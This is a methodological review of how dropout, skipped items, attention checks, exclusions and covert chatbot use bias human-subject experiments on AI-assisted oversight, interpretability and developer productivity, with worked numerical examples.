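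Ritchey and colleagues found a clear benefit from doubling pay, but 65 of the 73 people who dropped out of their study did so during the first part, which took about 20 minutes. Higher pay may persuade people to finish a tedious task they have already started, while doing less to bring them back weeks later. It also doesn't necessarily make them work better. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment with 359 Mechanical Turk workers that pay predicted attrition but had no substantial influence on performance.

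The timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. Gilsbach, Piepenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Participation in Web Tracking Studies Through Monetary Incentives*, invited 1,862 people in Germany to let software record their web browsing for 60 days. A guaranteed €5 made people more likely to agree to take part, but not more likely to stay. A payment for completing at least 30 active days increased the average from 27.7 to 35.6 active days, and €10 worked about as well as €40.

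Those averages cover only people who installed the software, and the conditional payment also persuaded more people to install it. If people who agreed but never installed it are counted as zero days, the averages are about 12 days without the payment and 19 with it, so differences in who installed the software do not fully explain the benefit. However, letting software run is much less work than checking legal claims. *In Crowd Veritas* cites an earlier study of continuous series of paid tasks, in which a bonus for reaching a milestone was the most effective way to keep workers until they reached it.

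A first round of questionnaires can serve the same purpose as the high hurdles described earlier. *A randomised controlled clinical and cost effectiveness trial*, the plan for a trial of an online parenting programme, randomizes people only after they complete the first set of questionnaires. The small version of the task served a similar purpose for the freelancers.

### The price of reliable participants

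Selecting reliable participants narrows the population a study describes. According to Jones, each additional 1,000 approved submissions on Prolific is associated with 23% higher odds of completing every session. At that rate, if one person has a 65% chance of finishing, someone with 3,000 more approvals has about a 78% chance. But people with thousands of approvals take studies almost as a job, and Jones warns that they are less naive. The people who stay can be unusual even without deliberate selection. In the web-tracking study, people with better computer skills were more likely to install the software and kept it running longer.

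High pay does not have to narrow the sample the way pre-selection can. It can keep people who would otherwise spend their time on something else, and *Does opting in or out affect the take up of incentives*, a trial within a long-running British health study, cites evidence that money can reduce selection bias. The freelancer experiment used both high pay and pre-selection for everyone, so it cannot show which of them kept people in. Of the 107 freelancers who stated their education, including the ten who worked without AI, 88 had at least a bachelor's degree. Sixteen had professional experience in medicine and ten in law, so selecting for reliability did not guarantee a sample of non-experts.

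The trait that keeps people in a study can also change how they respond to a protocol, even though punctual and committed freelancers may resemble the supervisors a company would hire. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its guiding questions likely to help. The instructions told participants to take these guiding questions seriously, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that some followed them mechanically. Cooperative people may be especially likely to do that. If so, choosing them made the guidance look worse than it would have with more stubborn judges. Researchers could test this by rating cooperativeness during the trial task and admitting some people with low ratings at the same pay.

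## Skipped items and inattentive raters in rater-assistance experiments

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had to judge every question. In other studies, raters can skip an item they find too hard, or click an answer without reading it. AI help may change how often they do either, which would change their measured accuracy even if their judgment didn't improve.

### How skipping changes accuracy

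Suppose raters judge 100 items with two options each. They are right on 90% of the 60 easy items and 55% of the 40 hard ones, or 76% overall. If they skip 20 of the hard items and the researchers exclude those, measured accuracy rises to 65 out of 80, or 81.3%. Dropout causes the same bias, but through missing people instead of missing items.

Suppose another group gets an AI assistant that doesn't improve their judgments but makes them confident enough to answer every item. The assistant's apparent effect depends on how the researchers treat skipped items.

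| Skipped items | Without assistant (20 skipped) | With assistant (none skipped) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 81.3% | 76% | −5.3 points |
| Counted as wrong | 65% | 76% | +11 points |
| Counted as half right | 75% | 76% | +1 point |

Counting skips as half right gives the most accurate estimate here, because these raters do little better than guessing on hard items. Researchers can avoid having to decide how to score skips by requiring an answer to every item and letting raters mark the ones they would have skipped.

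### Critiques of summaries and code

An early OpenAI experiment on AI critiques left labelers little room to skip items. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assigned six paid labelers to look for flaws in answers on each summary topic. Each labeler saw a different combination of one of three kinds of answer, with or without eight model-written critiques. If a labeler had already seen the text, the task went to someone else. Labelers could skip near-duplicate answers only when producing training data.

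Labelers found flaws in 78% of the model's own answers with help and 54% without. Some answers contained a flaw that another labeler had planted to mislead readers. Labelers found this flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

Labelers who gave up on this task wrote no critique, so their items stayed in the data, recorded as answers without flaws. With help, a careless labeler could click a button to adopt a suggestion and get credit for it. The people who had planted the flaws therefore judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of critiques written with help and 73% of those written without it, so labelers do not seem to have adopted suggestions indiscriminately.

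In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic model for code at OpenAI. Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program. They could decline tasks and declined 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. Other contractors, who did not know how each critique had been written, preferred critiques written with the model's help in 60% of comparisons.

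The declined tasks cannot explain this preference. If half the tasks came with help and nobody declined the same program in both conditions, 8% of the comparisons would be missing. Even if the unaided critiques had won all of those, the assisted critiques would still have won about 56% of all comparisons.

The choice of programs matters more. The 60% comes from programs in which a person had already caught a bug, so the comparison excluded bugs that everyone had missed. In a separate test, the model's critiques did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct.

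Another of the paper's comparisons uses a different set of answers for each rate. The critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When people reviewed the answers it flagged, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time, counting both flagged and unflagged answers. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers and people found nothing seriously wrong with the rest, the rate with critiques would also be 6% across all answers.

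### Counting uncertainty as a mistake

In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters could press a Skip button or answer "Can't confidently assess", though the instructions asked them to avoid both. The researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. On the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time, and raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% (p = 0.023).

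Under this scoring rule, an assistant can raise accuracy just by persuading unsure raters to guess, since half of the guesses will be right. This would explain the whole 6-point gain only if raters with the evidence chose "Can't confidently assess" 12 percentage points less often than raters without it. That seems unlikely given the instructions, but counting these answers in each group would show whether it happened.

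When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. The paper attributes this to practice, but average accuracy would also rise if weaker raters had left the pool. Comparing only people who took part both times would separate the two explanations.

### When accepting the AI's answer saves work

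In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The experiment included 2,784 people who had each judged all ten tables. A random half had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, so accepting it took less effort than rejecting it.

People who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), but the difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for the raters' characteristics.

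The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. A rater who accepted every suggestion would be right 43% of the time, and one who rejected every suggestion would be right 57% of the time. In tasks like this, an inattentive rater's score depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether accepting or rejecting takes less effort.

Extra typing may also make people quit, which removes them from the data. However, if an additional 5% of the typing group had quit, they would need to have been 40 points less accurate than those who stayed to produce the 2-point difference.

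Attrition matters more for the paper's finding that people with negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week before the main task, but only 1,230 of the 3,187 respondents came back. The researchers filled the other places with people who had not taken the survey. These newcomers were about as accurate as the returning participants who liked AI, so returning participants were more accurate on average than newcomers. People who come back may differ in other ways too, so the link between attitudes and accuracy may not hold for those who stayed away.

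### How guessing dilutes accuracy

Suppose that a share p of raters guess on items with two options, and that the others are right with probability a. The observed accuracy is

(1 − p)a + 0.5p.

If attentive raters are right 65% of the time and a quarter of raters guess, observed accuracy is 61.3%. An assistant that makes the task more interesting might cut the share who guess to 10%. Observed accuracy then rises to 63.5%, although nobody has become better at judging the items. In general, when the share of guessers falls from p₀ to p₁, the gain is

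(a − 0.5)(p₀ − p₁).

This model can account for much of the pattern in the fact-checking experiment. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had rated correctly, and from 61.5% to 64.0% on those it had rated incorrectly. If the evidence only stopped people from guessing, and 26% of unaided raters had guessed, the model predicts unaided accuracies of 71.7% and 60.4%, close to the observed 71.3% and 61.5%. The paper instead interprets the pattern as a sign that raters trusted the AI to the right degree.

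Attention is still unlikely to explain the whole gain. A quarter would be a large share of guessers in a pool that the researchers had filtered for general competence. Other versions of the assistant also put new material on the screen, and none significantly improved overall accuracy. Researchers could estimate p directly by including catch trials, which are items any attentive person would get right.

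Removing careless answers can also hide a gain in attention. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people completed short tasks alone or with a chatbot, reports excluding 6.3% of responses from people working alone and 4.0% from those with the chatbot. If the excluded responses in a study of accuracy scored 50 points lower than the rest, exclusions at these rates would understate the benefit of the help by about 1 point.

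### When better attention is a real benefit

Whether a gain in attention counts as a benefit of the assistant depends on the job the experiment represents. Companies that train AI models use many paid raters, some of whom will be bored or tired, so an assistant that keeps raters alert improves the training data. Saunders and colleagues saw their critiques partly as a way to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful".

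The same gain may matter little if the real supervisors are experts making a few important decisions, because they would probably pay attention anyway. The gain may also fade once the assistant is no longer new, and shorter sessions might produce it more cheaply. Comparing the assistant with another way of keeping people alert would show whether the assistant's content adds anything.

Attention helps least on the hardest items, which is the more serious limitation for scalable oversight. If attentive raters are right only 55% of the time, cutting the share of guessers from 25% to 10% adds less than 1 percentage point to accuracy. Oversight protocols are meant to improve attentive raters' accuracy, and more attention can never raise overall accuracy above that level.

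### A check on what participants remember

Some attention checks, like the one in the nuclear weapons experiment, ask participants about what the researchers varied. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with an AI system's verdict on whether each account was true. The system was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants followed the more accurate system more closely, but they departed further from the AI's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it said that someone was lying. Their involvement either worsened the system's performance or made no difference.

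The researchers recruited 493 people and kept 373. They removed 66 for failing to move two sliders to the requested positions. They allowed small errors on this check because some participants reported that the sliders had shifted. They removed 2 more for giving the same response repeatedly, and 52 for failing to pick the system's accuracy from six options after the task.

To pass this last check, participants had to notice the accuracy figure, consider it worth remembering, and still recall it after judging ten accounts. An attentive participant could therefore fail by reading every account carefully but ignoring the AI, or by using the figure at first and then forgetting it.

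The check therefore tends to remove people on whom the system's accuracy had little effect. Someone guessing among six options passes one time in six. Since 52 people failed, about 62 of the 427 who had passed the slider check probably did not know the answer. If higher accuracy made everyone else follow the system 10 points more closely but had no effect on these 62, the average effect would be 8.5 points among all 427 people and 9.7 points after the exclusions.

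One of the two figures may also be easier to remember, which could make the groups differ. The finding about confidence is safer because every participant saw verdicts at all five confidence levels. Exclusions therefore cannot make the participants who saw one level differ from those who saw another.

The larger figure would apply to a company that makes sure its supervisors know how accurate a system is. But real supervisors may ignore this information, and an experiment that removes those who do cannot measure how often this happens.

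### For and against attention checks

Whether people appear to outperform a model can depend on attention checks. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Participants from Mechanical Turk read about a person who puts an object in one place and another who then moves it. They then completed a sentence about where the first person would look for it.

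Of the 1,156 participants, 513 failed at least one of two attention checks, which asked where the object had been at the start and at the end. After these and a few other exclusions, 613 remained.

| Answers included | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 55.8% |
| Only those naming one of the two places | 73.1% |
| Only those from retained participants | 82.7% |

The language model GPT-3 scored 74.5%, so people beat it only after the exclusions. Trott and colleagues had preregistered their exclusion criteria, and the published figures support the exclusions. They imply that about 270 of the excluded participants named one of the two places and that about 51% of those were right, as guessing would produce. These answers add only noise if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try.

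The attention checks overlapped with the task, because participants had to remember where the object was to work out where a character would look. Some of those who failed the checks may have read the story and become confused, and confusion is part of human performance. GPT-3 answered both checks correctly for 86% of the stories, but its score covers all of them. Keeping only those stories would put its accuracy between 70% and 87%, so it might have beaten the retained participants.

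Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) chose not to use attention checks in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They cite evidence that some people deliberately fail such checks because they find them controlling, and that the checks disproportionately remove young and less educated people. The survey company did remove incomplete, nonsensical and machine-generated responses. The remaining 29,259 responses showed no significant overall difference between people and GPT-4.

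This study could tolerate guessing because it compared the models with the majority answer to each statement, based on roughly 50 people per version. If 30% of them guess and the others are right 80% of the time, individuals average 71%, but the majority is right more than 99% of the time. In an oversight experiment that measures the accuracy of a single judge, guessing would lower the measured accuracy.

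Strict checks can also remove a large part of the sample. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) kept 60% of participants in one experiment and 70% in another. One of its rules excluded people who chose an option that was never better than the alternative. This rule may catch careless clicking, but it also removes people who do not understand the choice, whom a study of attitudes to risk may need to include.

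Attention checks that ask for an opinion can fail people who are paying attention. In an experiment on AI-suggested labels for quotations, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used check questions on which most earlier annotators had agreed. For one set of quotations, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed with each label, and for the other, 15 to 18 of 20. So for each check question, between 7% and 25% of the earlier annotators had given an answer that the check would treat as wrong.

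Excluding raters sometimes leaves a study's conclusion unchanged. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the human reference labels more than crowd workers did, by 0.129 on a standard measure of agreement. Excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout only reduced the gap to 0.120.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who secretly uses a chatbot may answer every item and pass every attention check. In an experiment on AI help, this means that some of the unaided group are actually assisted. If the chatbot is as useful as the official assistant, a true benefit of 10 points will be measured as 9.2 points when 8% of unaided raters use the chatbot, and as 1.6 points when 84% do.

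For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of having used a chatbot, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure represents only 4 of 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Most estimates from the earlier studies they cite were between 21% and 46%.

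Researchers running the surveys flagged people who had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who had pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted using it. This method suits written answers better than oversight experiments, in which a judge can read a chatbot's verdict and click the same option. Switching between browser tabs was an unreliable sign of AI use even in these surveys, and it would be useless in a fact-checking task that requires people to search the web.

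Of the suspected chatbot users, 67% answered a reading comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answer this question easily, so Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used them for written answers and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the 153 others, so the gap may reflect differences between the two platforms more than chatbot use.

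In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing answers written by a language model. Of those 44, only 5 had used automated detectors, and 17 had rejected submissions.

Strict detection of AI use may remove honest participants. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which people labeled online posts about well-being, asked participants not to use AI and flagged anyone who copied text. At the screening stage, this stopped 38% of those who had begun the study. Some of them may have copied text only to look up a word. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 31% of responses involved some copying or pasting, but only 23% met their stricter criteria for suspected chatbot use.

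When participants copied text during the main task, the well-being study removed only the affected answers. If people use a chatbot mainly for hard items, removing those answers raises measured accuracy, just as skipping the items would. Keeping the answers would also be misleading, because measured accuracy on hard items would then partly reflect the chatbot's performance.

There is little direct evidence that people use chatbots more on hard items. Xu and Malkin suspected 4 of 50 people of using a chatbot in a five-minute survey and 1 of 50 in a ten-minute one. They therefore found no sign that length encouraged chatbot use, but a longer survey is not necessarily harder. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used a more suitable design, in which 498 people completed easy or hard tasks chosen at random. The page included an optional chatbot and recorded whether they used it. The paper also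 found that people underestimate how often others use AI and overestimate how much it helps on simple tasks. People may use chatbots differently in secret than when researchers openly allow it.

Preventing chatbot use can create new problems. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were of low quality, such as answering "yes" to an open question. Another 14% lacked the usual keystroke record, which suggests that some participants had disabled the tracking. On Prolific, the researchers suspected none of the 50 people they had only asked not to use AI of using it, compared with 4 of the 50 they hadn't asked. That difference could be due to chance, but asking takes almost no effort.

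## Catch trials and exclusions in interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers often use human studies to test their explanations of how AI models work. A confusing explanation makes people answer the experiment's questions badly, and it can also make them fail the checks used to decide whose answers count. If researchers remove everyone who fails, they may remove the people the explanation confused, which would make the explanation look better than it is.

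### How researchers measure understanding

In the most common test, people predict what a model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), for example, participants saw explanations of how a model had classified photos of birds and picked the class they thought it had chosen. An answer counted as correct if it matched the model's, even when the model had misidentified the bird.

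Some interpretability experiments ask people to spot a model's mistakes or to work out which images a part of the model responds to. Researchers treat participants' accuracy as a measure of how understandable the model or explanation is. Excluding participants requires particular care in these experiments because confusion is part of what the researchers are measuring.

### A large experiment on vision models

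In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether larger and newer image-recognition models are easier to understand. They examined nine models one unit at a time. A unit is a small component of the network that responds to certain patterns, such as feathers.

In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that have the opposite effect, then decided which of two new photos activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The 18 reference images were photos for some participants and, for others, synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to push the unit's response as high or as low as possible.

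The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. After at least five practice trials, they did 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials, which had obvious answers. The researchers rejected a worker's responses for any of these reasons:

- needing more than three attempts to solve the practice trials (the main text gives the limit as two)
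- getting fewer than four of the five catch trials right
- spending less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- taking less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500 seconds overall
- choosing the photo in the same position in more than 90% of trials

The study collected 133,310 responses and kept 76,000 (57%). Of the 57,310 rejected, 10,570 were rejected only because they came from workers who had taken part more than once. Of the other 122,740 responses collected, 38% failed at least one quality check, although most participants passed each individual check.

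People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when they had photos as references. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images helped less than photos for every model the researchers tested with both. When the two new photos activated the unit a little less extremely, accuracy fell sharply with photos as references and almost to chance with synthetic images.

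### Whether the checks were equally easy

The practice trials used the same type of reference image as the real ones. If synthetic images are harder to interpret, the practice test was harder for the people who saw them. Even a modest difference would matter, because people had to get all the practice trials right. With five new trials per attempt, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 42% for someone who is right 70% of the time. The paper describes the catch trials as obvious and hand-picked, but doesn't report whether their reference images also differed between the groups.

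The paper reports how many people failed each check but does not break this down by model or type of image. In the comparison between photos and synthetic images, the bias probably runs against the published finding. A harder practice test would have made the remaining synthetic group more capable, yet that group still did worse, so the true advantage of photos may be larger than the published one.

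The comparison between models is more vulnerable to bias from exclusions. The practice trials seem to have come from one pool of twelve for each type of image, so they would have been equally hard whichever model a person saw later. But the catch trials came in the middle of the real trials, which depended on the model. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that workers may answer randomly if they are "frustrated due to the task difficulty". If a confusing model made more people give up, the checks would have removed more of that model's lowest scores.

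The main finding is that the models hardly differ, but uneven exclusions could hide a difference. The researchers considered a gap of 10 percentage points practically relevant. Suppose the people they kept were right 80% of the time and the people they removed were guessing. To hide a 10-point gap between two models, the checks would have had to remove, for example, 55% of the people who saw one model and only 22% of those who saw the other. That is unlikely, since everyone did the same kind of task and came from the same pool of workers. A 3-point gap could be hidden much more easily, because the exclusion rates would need to differ by only 10 points.

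Uneven losses don't show in the final group sizes, because the researchers kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each model and type of image. But they published the rejected responses, so anyone can count these by model and calculate accuracy with and without them.

### When confusion causes both errors and failed checks

Any exclusion based on something measured after assignment can bias a comparison, as the reading-speed cutoff in the 2026 debate experiment illustrated. When a check depends on understanding the explanation, the direction is easier to predict, because the bias usually favors the more confusing explanation.

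Suppose two groups each consist of 50 able people and 50 less able ones. In the group that sees a clear explanation, the able people are right 90% of the time and the others 70%. In the group that sees a confusing one, these figures fall to 85% and 50%. The table shows the results if researchers exclude people who fail a test on the explanation, or people who fail catch trials unrelated to it.

| People included | Clear explanation | Confusing explanation |
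|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 67.5% |
| Those who pass a test on the explanation | 80% | 85% |
| Those who pass trivial catch trials | 80% | 71.9% |

In the second row, everyone understands the clear explanation, but the 50 less able people don't understand the confusing one. Excluding them makes the confusing explanation look 5 percentage points better than the clear one instead of 12.5 points worse. In the third row, 20 of the less able people get so frustrated by the confusing explanation that they click at random and fail even the trivial catch trials. Excluding them shrinks the gap to about 8 points, though the confusing explanation still looks worse.

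### Tests of understanding in practice

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the riskier kind of screening test, which covered how each participant's explanation method worked as well as the experiment's procedure. They randomly assigned 32 undergraduates to one of five explanation methods and one of two kinds of data, and later tested ten of them again with a different combination. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Two people scored too low on the screening test to continue, and the researchers removed a third for finishing extremely quickly. The paper does not report which methods these three had seen.

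Excluding even one participant could change the results of an experiment this small. LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the model's prediction, produced the clearest improvement, raising accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on a task about people's incomes (p = 0.014). That figure is based on 179 responses, about as many as three participants would give. If one of the two people who failed the screening test had been in this group and had not improved, the gain would have been about 8.6 points. With ten groups, the chance that at least one of those two people was in this group is about one in five.

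Hase and Bansal prevented another kind of selection by making participants predict the model's output for every input. If participants could skip inputs, a method whose explanations apply to only a few cases would look better than it is.

A test of understanding can also be very easy. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Before they could proceed, participants had to answer a multiple-choice question about how many features the model used.

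People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw either formula were worse at correcting a serious overestimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the odd layout.

Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, the researchers excluded one person, who had reported technical difficulties. The main text does not give the number of people in each group who quit or failed the question about features. Group sizes in the first experiment ranged only from 247 to 256. If a computer assigned 1,250 people to five groups by simple chance, the sizes would be this similar less than 1% of the time. The software probably balanced the groups, so their similar sizes are not evidence that people dropped out at similar rates.

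The third experiment allows a better check because everyone estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before the researchers introduced the model. Comparing these first estimates could show whether the groups started out equally good at the task. In that experiment, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

Researchers can also test understanding without removing anyone. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. In the main task, participants saw four possible predictions for a photo, each with an explanation but no label, and had to pick the correct one. With ProtoTree, a method that classifies images using a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no decisions), participants picked the correct prediction only 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

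To check whether participants understood decision trees, the researchers gave them a simple example and asked whether its prediction was correct. Participants answered 86.5% of these questions correctly. With two possible answers, this suggests that about 27% of them were guessing. If those people also guessed in the main task, everyone else would have been right about 37% of the time, which is still poor. The main text mentions no exclusions based on these questions, and readers can use the published figures to judge how much misunderstanding could have affected the results.

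The main text does not mention attention checks or dropout. Sessions averaged 13.6 minutes with the slowest explanation method and 6.6 minutes with the fastest, so dropout may have differed between methods.

The study's most worrying result for oversight is that when participants judged one prediction at a time, they believed about 60% of the wrong ones. Random clicking is unlikely to explain this. It would give a rate of 50%, so if some participants clicked at random, the others must have believed more than 60% of the wrong predictions. However, a habit of agreeing with whatever appears on the screen could explain the result.

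### Catch trials that do not depend on the explanation

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by using catch trials that are trivially easy and the same for every group. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used such trials in an experiment on parole decisions. Some questions looked like ordinary cases, but an instruction to give a particular answer replaced the information about the candidate. People could follow the instruction without understanding any explanation. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed most of the catch trials, but every participant passed all of them.

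Making checks equally easy sometimes requires different checks for different groups. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photo, each with a different part covered, and asked which would activate a unit more. Four groups saw different kinds of reference images, and a fifth saw none.

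The ordinary catch trials would not have been obvious to participants who saw no reference images, so the researchers replaced the wrong option with an image chosen for a different unit. They also did not require this group to solve a block of practice trials, because its members had no way to know the right answers. The other groups had to get all four trials in a block right within five attempts.

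These changes were sensible, but they meant that only the groups with reference images had to pass the practice test. People who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for people without reference images. The practice test could account for part of this gain by removing people who would have guessed.

Guessing probably explains only a small part of the 7-point gain in accuracy from reference images. If 10% of the group without reference images were guessing, the rest were right about 61% of the time, and guessing would account for only about 1 of the 7 points. It would account for the whole gain only if 41% of the group were guessing. Everyone also had to get at least two of three catch trials right, which someone who guesses does only half the time.

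### A misunderstanding that the first check missed

Participants can pass a trivial check and still misunderstand the task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested tutorials that taught people to recognize fake hotel reviews from patterns that a model had learned. The fake reviews came from people who had only imagined staying at the hotel. The word "Chicago" was more common in these reviews, perhaps because the writers had never been there and mentioned the city instead of specific places.

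The researchers first tried the tutorials on 16 engineering students, who explained their reasoning aloud. Some thought an AI had written the fake reviews, and one admitted skipping the instruction box. The attention check at the time would not have caught this, because its only question was about the purpose of the study. A wrong answer immediately disqualified the participant.

For the main experiments, Lai and colleagues added three questions. The first asked whether an AI had generated the fake reviews, the second what color a highlighted word was, and the third whether a statement about the upcoming training was true. Participants could now confirm their answers before submitting them, so a single misclick no longer disqualified them. Someone answering at random would have passed the old check one time in four and the new one about one time in 32.

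The comprehension check varied somewhat between groups because the question about training depended on which tutorial participants would receive. But they answered it before the tutorial began, so a confusing tutorial could not have caused them to fail. This is a good way to test understanding of the task separately from the explanation. In each experiment, 80 people per group finished, but the paper does not report how many people the check disqualified or how many quit.

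Researchers can correct a participant's misunderstanding and let them continue instead of disqualifying them. This keeps people who may be capable of doing the task. It also resembles real oversight more closely, since a company would probably explain the job again before dismissing a confused supervisor.

### Exclusions in 2026 studies

*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) investigated what makes solutions to optimization problems easy for people to understand. It excluded 41 of the 114 people (36%) who completed its exploratory study and 14 of the 87 (16%) who completed its confirmatory study, leaving 73 participants in each.

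The paper lists exclusions by reason. Participants were excluded if they failed both catch trials, or if they used a button for reporting duplicated solutions in at least two ordinary trials. The button rule could remove careful participants who could not see the difference between two solutions. That confusion may be related to what the study measures, since it is about how people understand solutions.

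*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether AI-written text helps people understand charts that explain a model. As preregistered, its main analysis included everyone who had rated all the explanations. Excluding people who failed at least one of three attention checks would have removed 53 participants, or 41.4% of the sample, but the results were nearly identical without them.

Removing these 53 people did not make the effects clearly larger, as it should have if they had all been clicking at random, so many of them were probably paying attention. Two of the checks were very easy (whether 2010 came after 1990 and whether 6 plus 19 equals 15). The third was a comprehension question with several correct options, which an attentive person could more easily get wrong.

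Each participant rated charts both with and without the text, so excluding people could not have made the groups differ. Another eight of the 137 people who started dropped out before they saw any charts, so the explanations cannot have driven them away. However, the study measured how well people felt they understood the charts and how much they trusted them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they answered correctly, so exclusions might matter more in a study that measures accuracy.

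Some interpretability researchers replace human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can predict the explained model's behavior without using the explanation. Their accuracy may then be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

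## Uneven losses between groups in three experiments reported in 2026

Three experiments reported in 2026 measured how well people work with AI, or without it after losing access, rather than how well they oversee it. They matter for oversight research because they document losses that oversight studies seldom report. Some people refused to take part, some withheld tasks, and one group was missing many more results than the other.

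### Developers who did not want to work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Developers picked tasks from their own projects and described each one before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. They then recorded how long each task took.

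| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. METR calls the result for returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could mistake for a slowdown. Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

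METR does not trust the new estimates much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did join became more selective about their tasks, and 30% to 50% of developers said in a survey that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

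Developers who refuse to join or withhold a task do so before random assignment, so the comparison between tasks with and without AI remains fair. But the estimates then cover only the effect of AI on tasks that developers are willing to do without it. METR infers that its estimates probably understate how much time AI saves these developers, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which AI would save the most time.

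A few withheld tasks could make a large difference to the average effect. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, a reduction of 90%. If such tasks make up a tenth of someone's work and AI cuts the time on everything else by 4%, the average reduction across all tasks is 23%, calculated as a geometric mean because the effects are ratios. If AI only halved the time on the withheld tasks, the average reduction would be 10%.

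METR's inference depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up, and they are not very good at judging its benefits. In the first experiment, they overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, as METR (2026) noted in a later survey of technical workers. However, a blogger's reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the inference some support. It estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This evidence is weak, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

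TFD also roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large saving, but 20% is not an upper limit, since AI may help more with the withheld tasks than with any that developers submitted.

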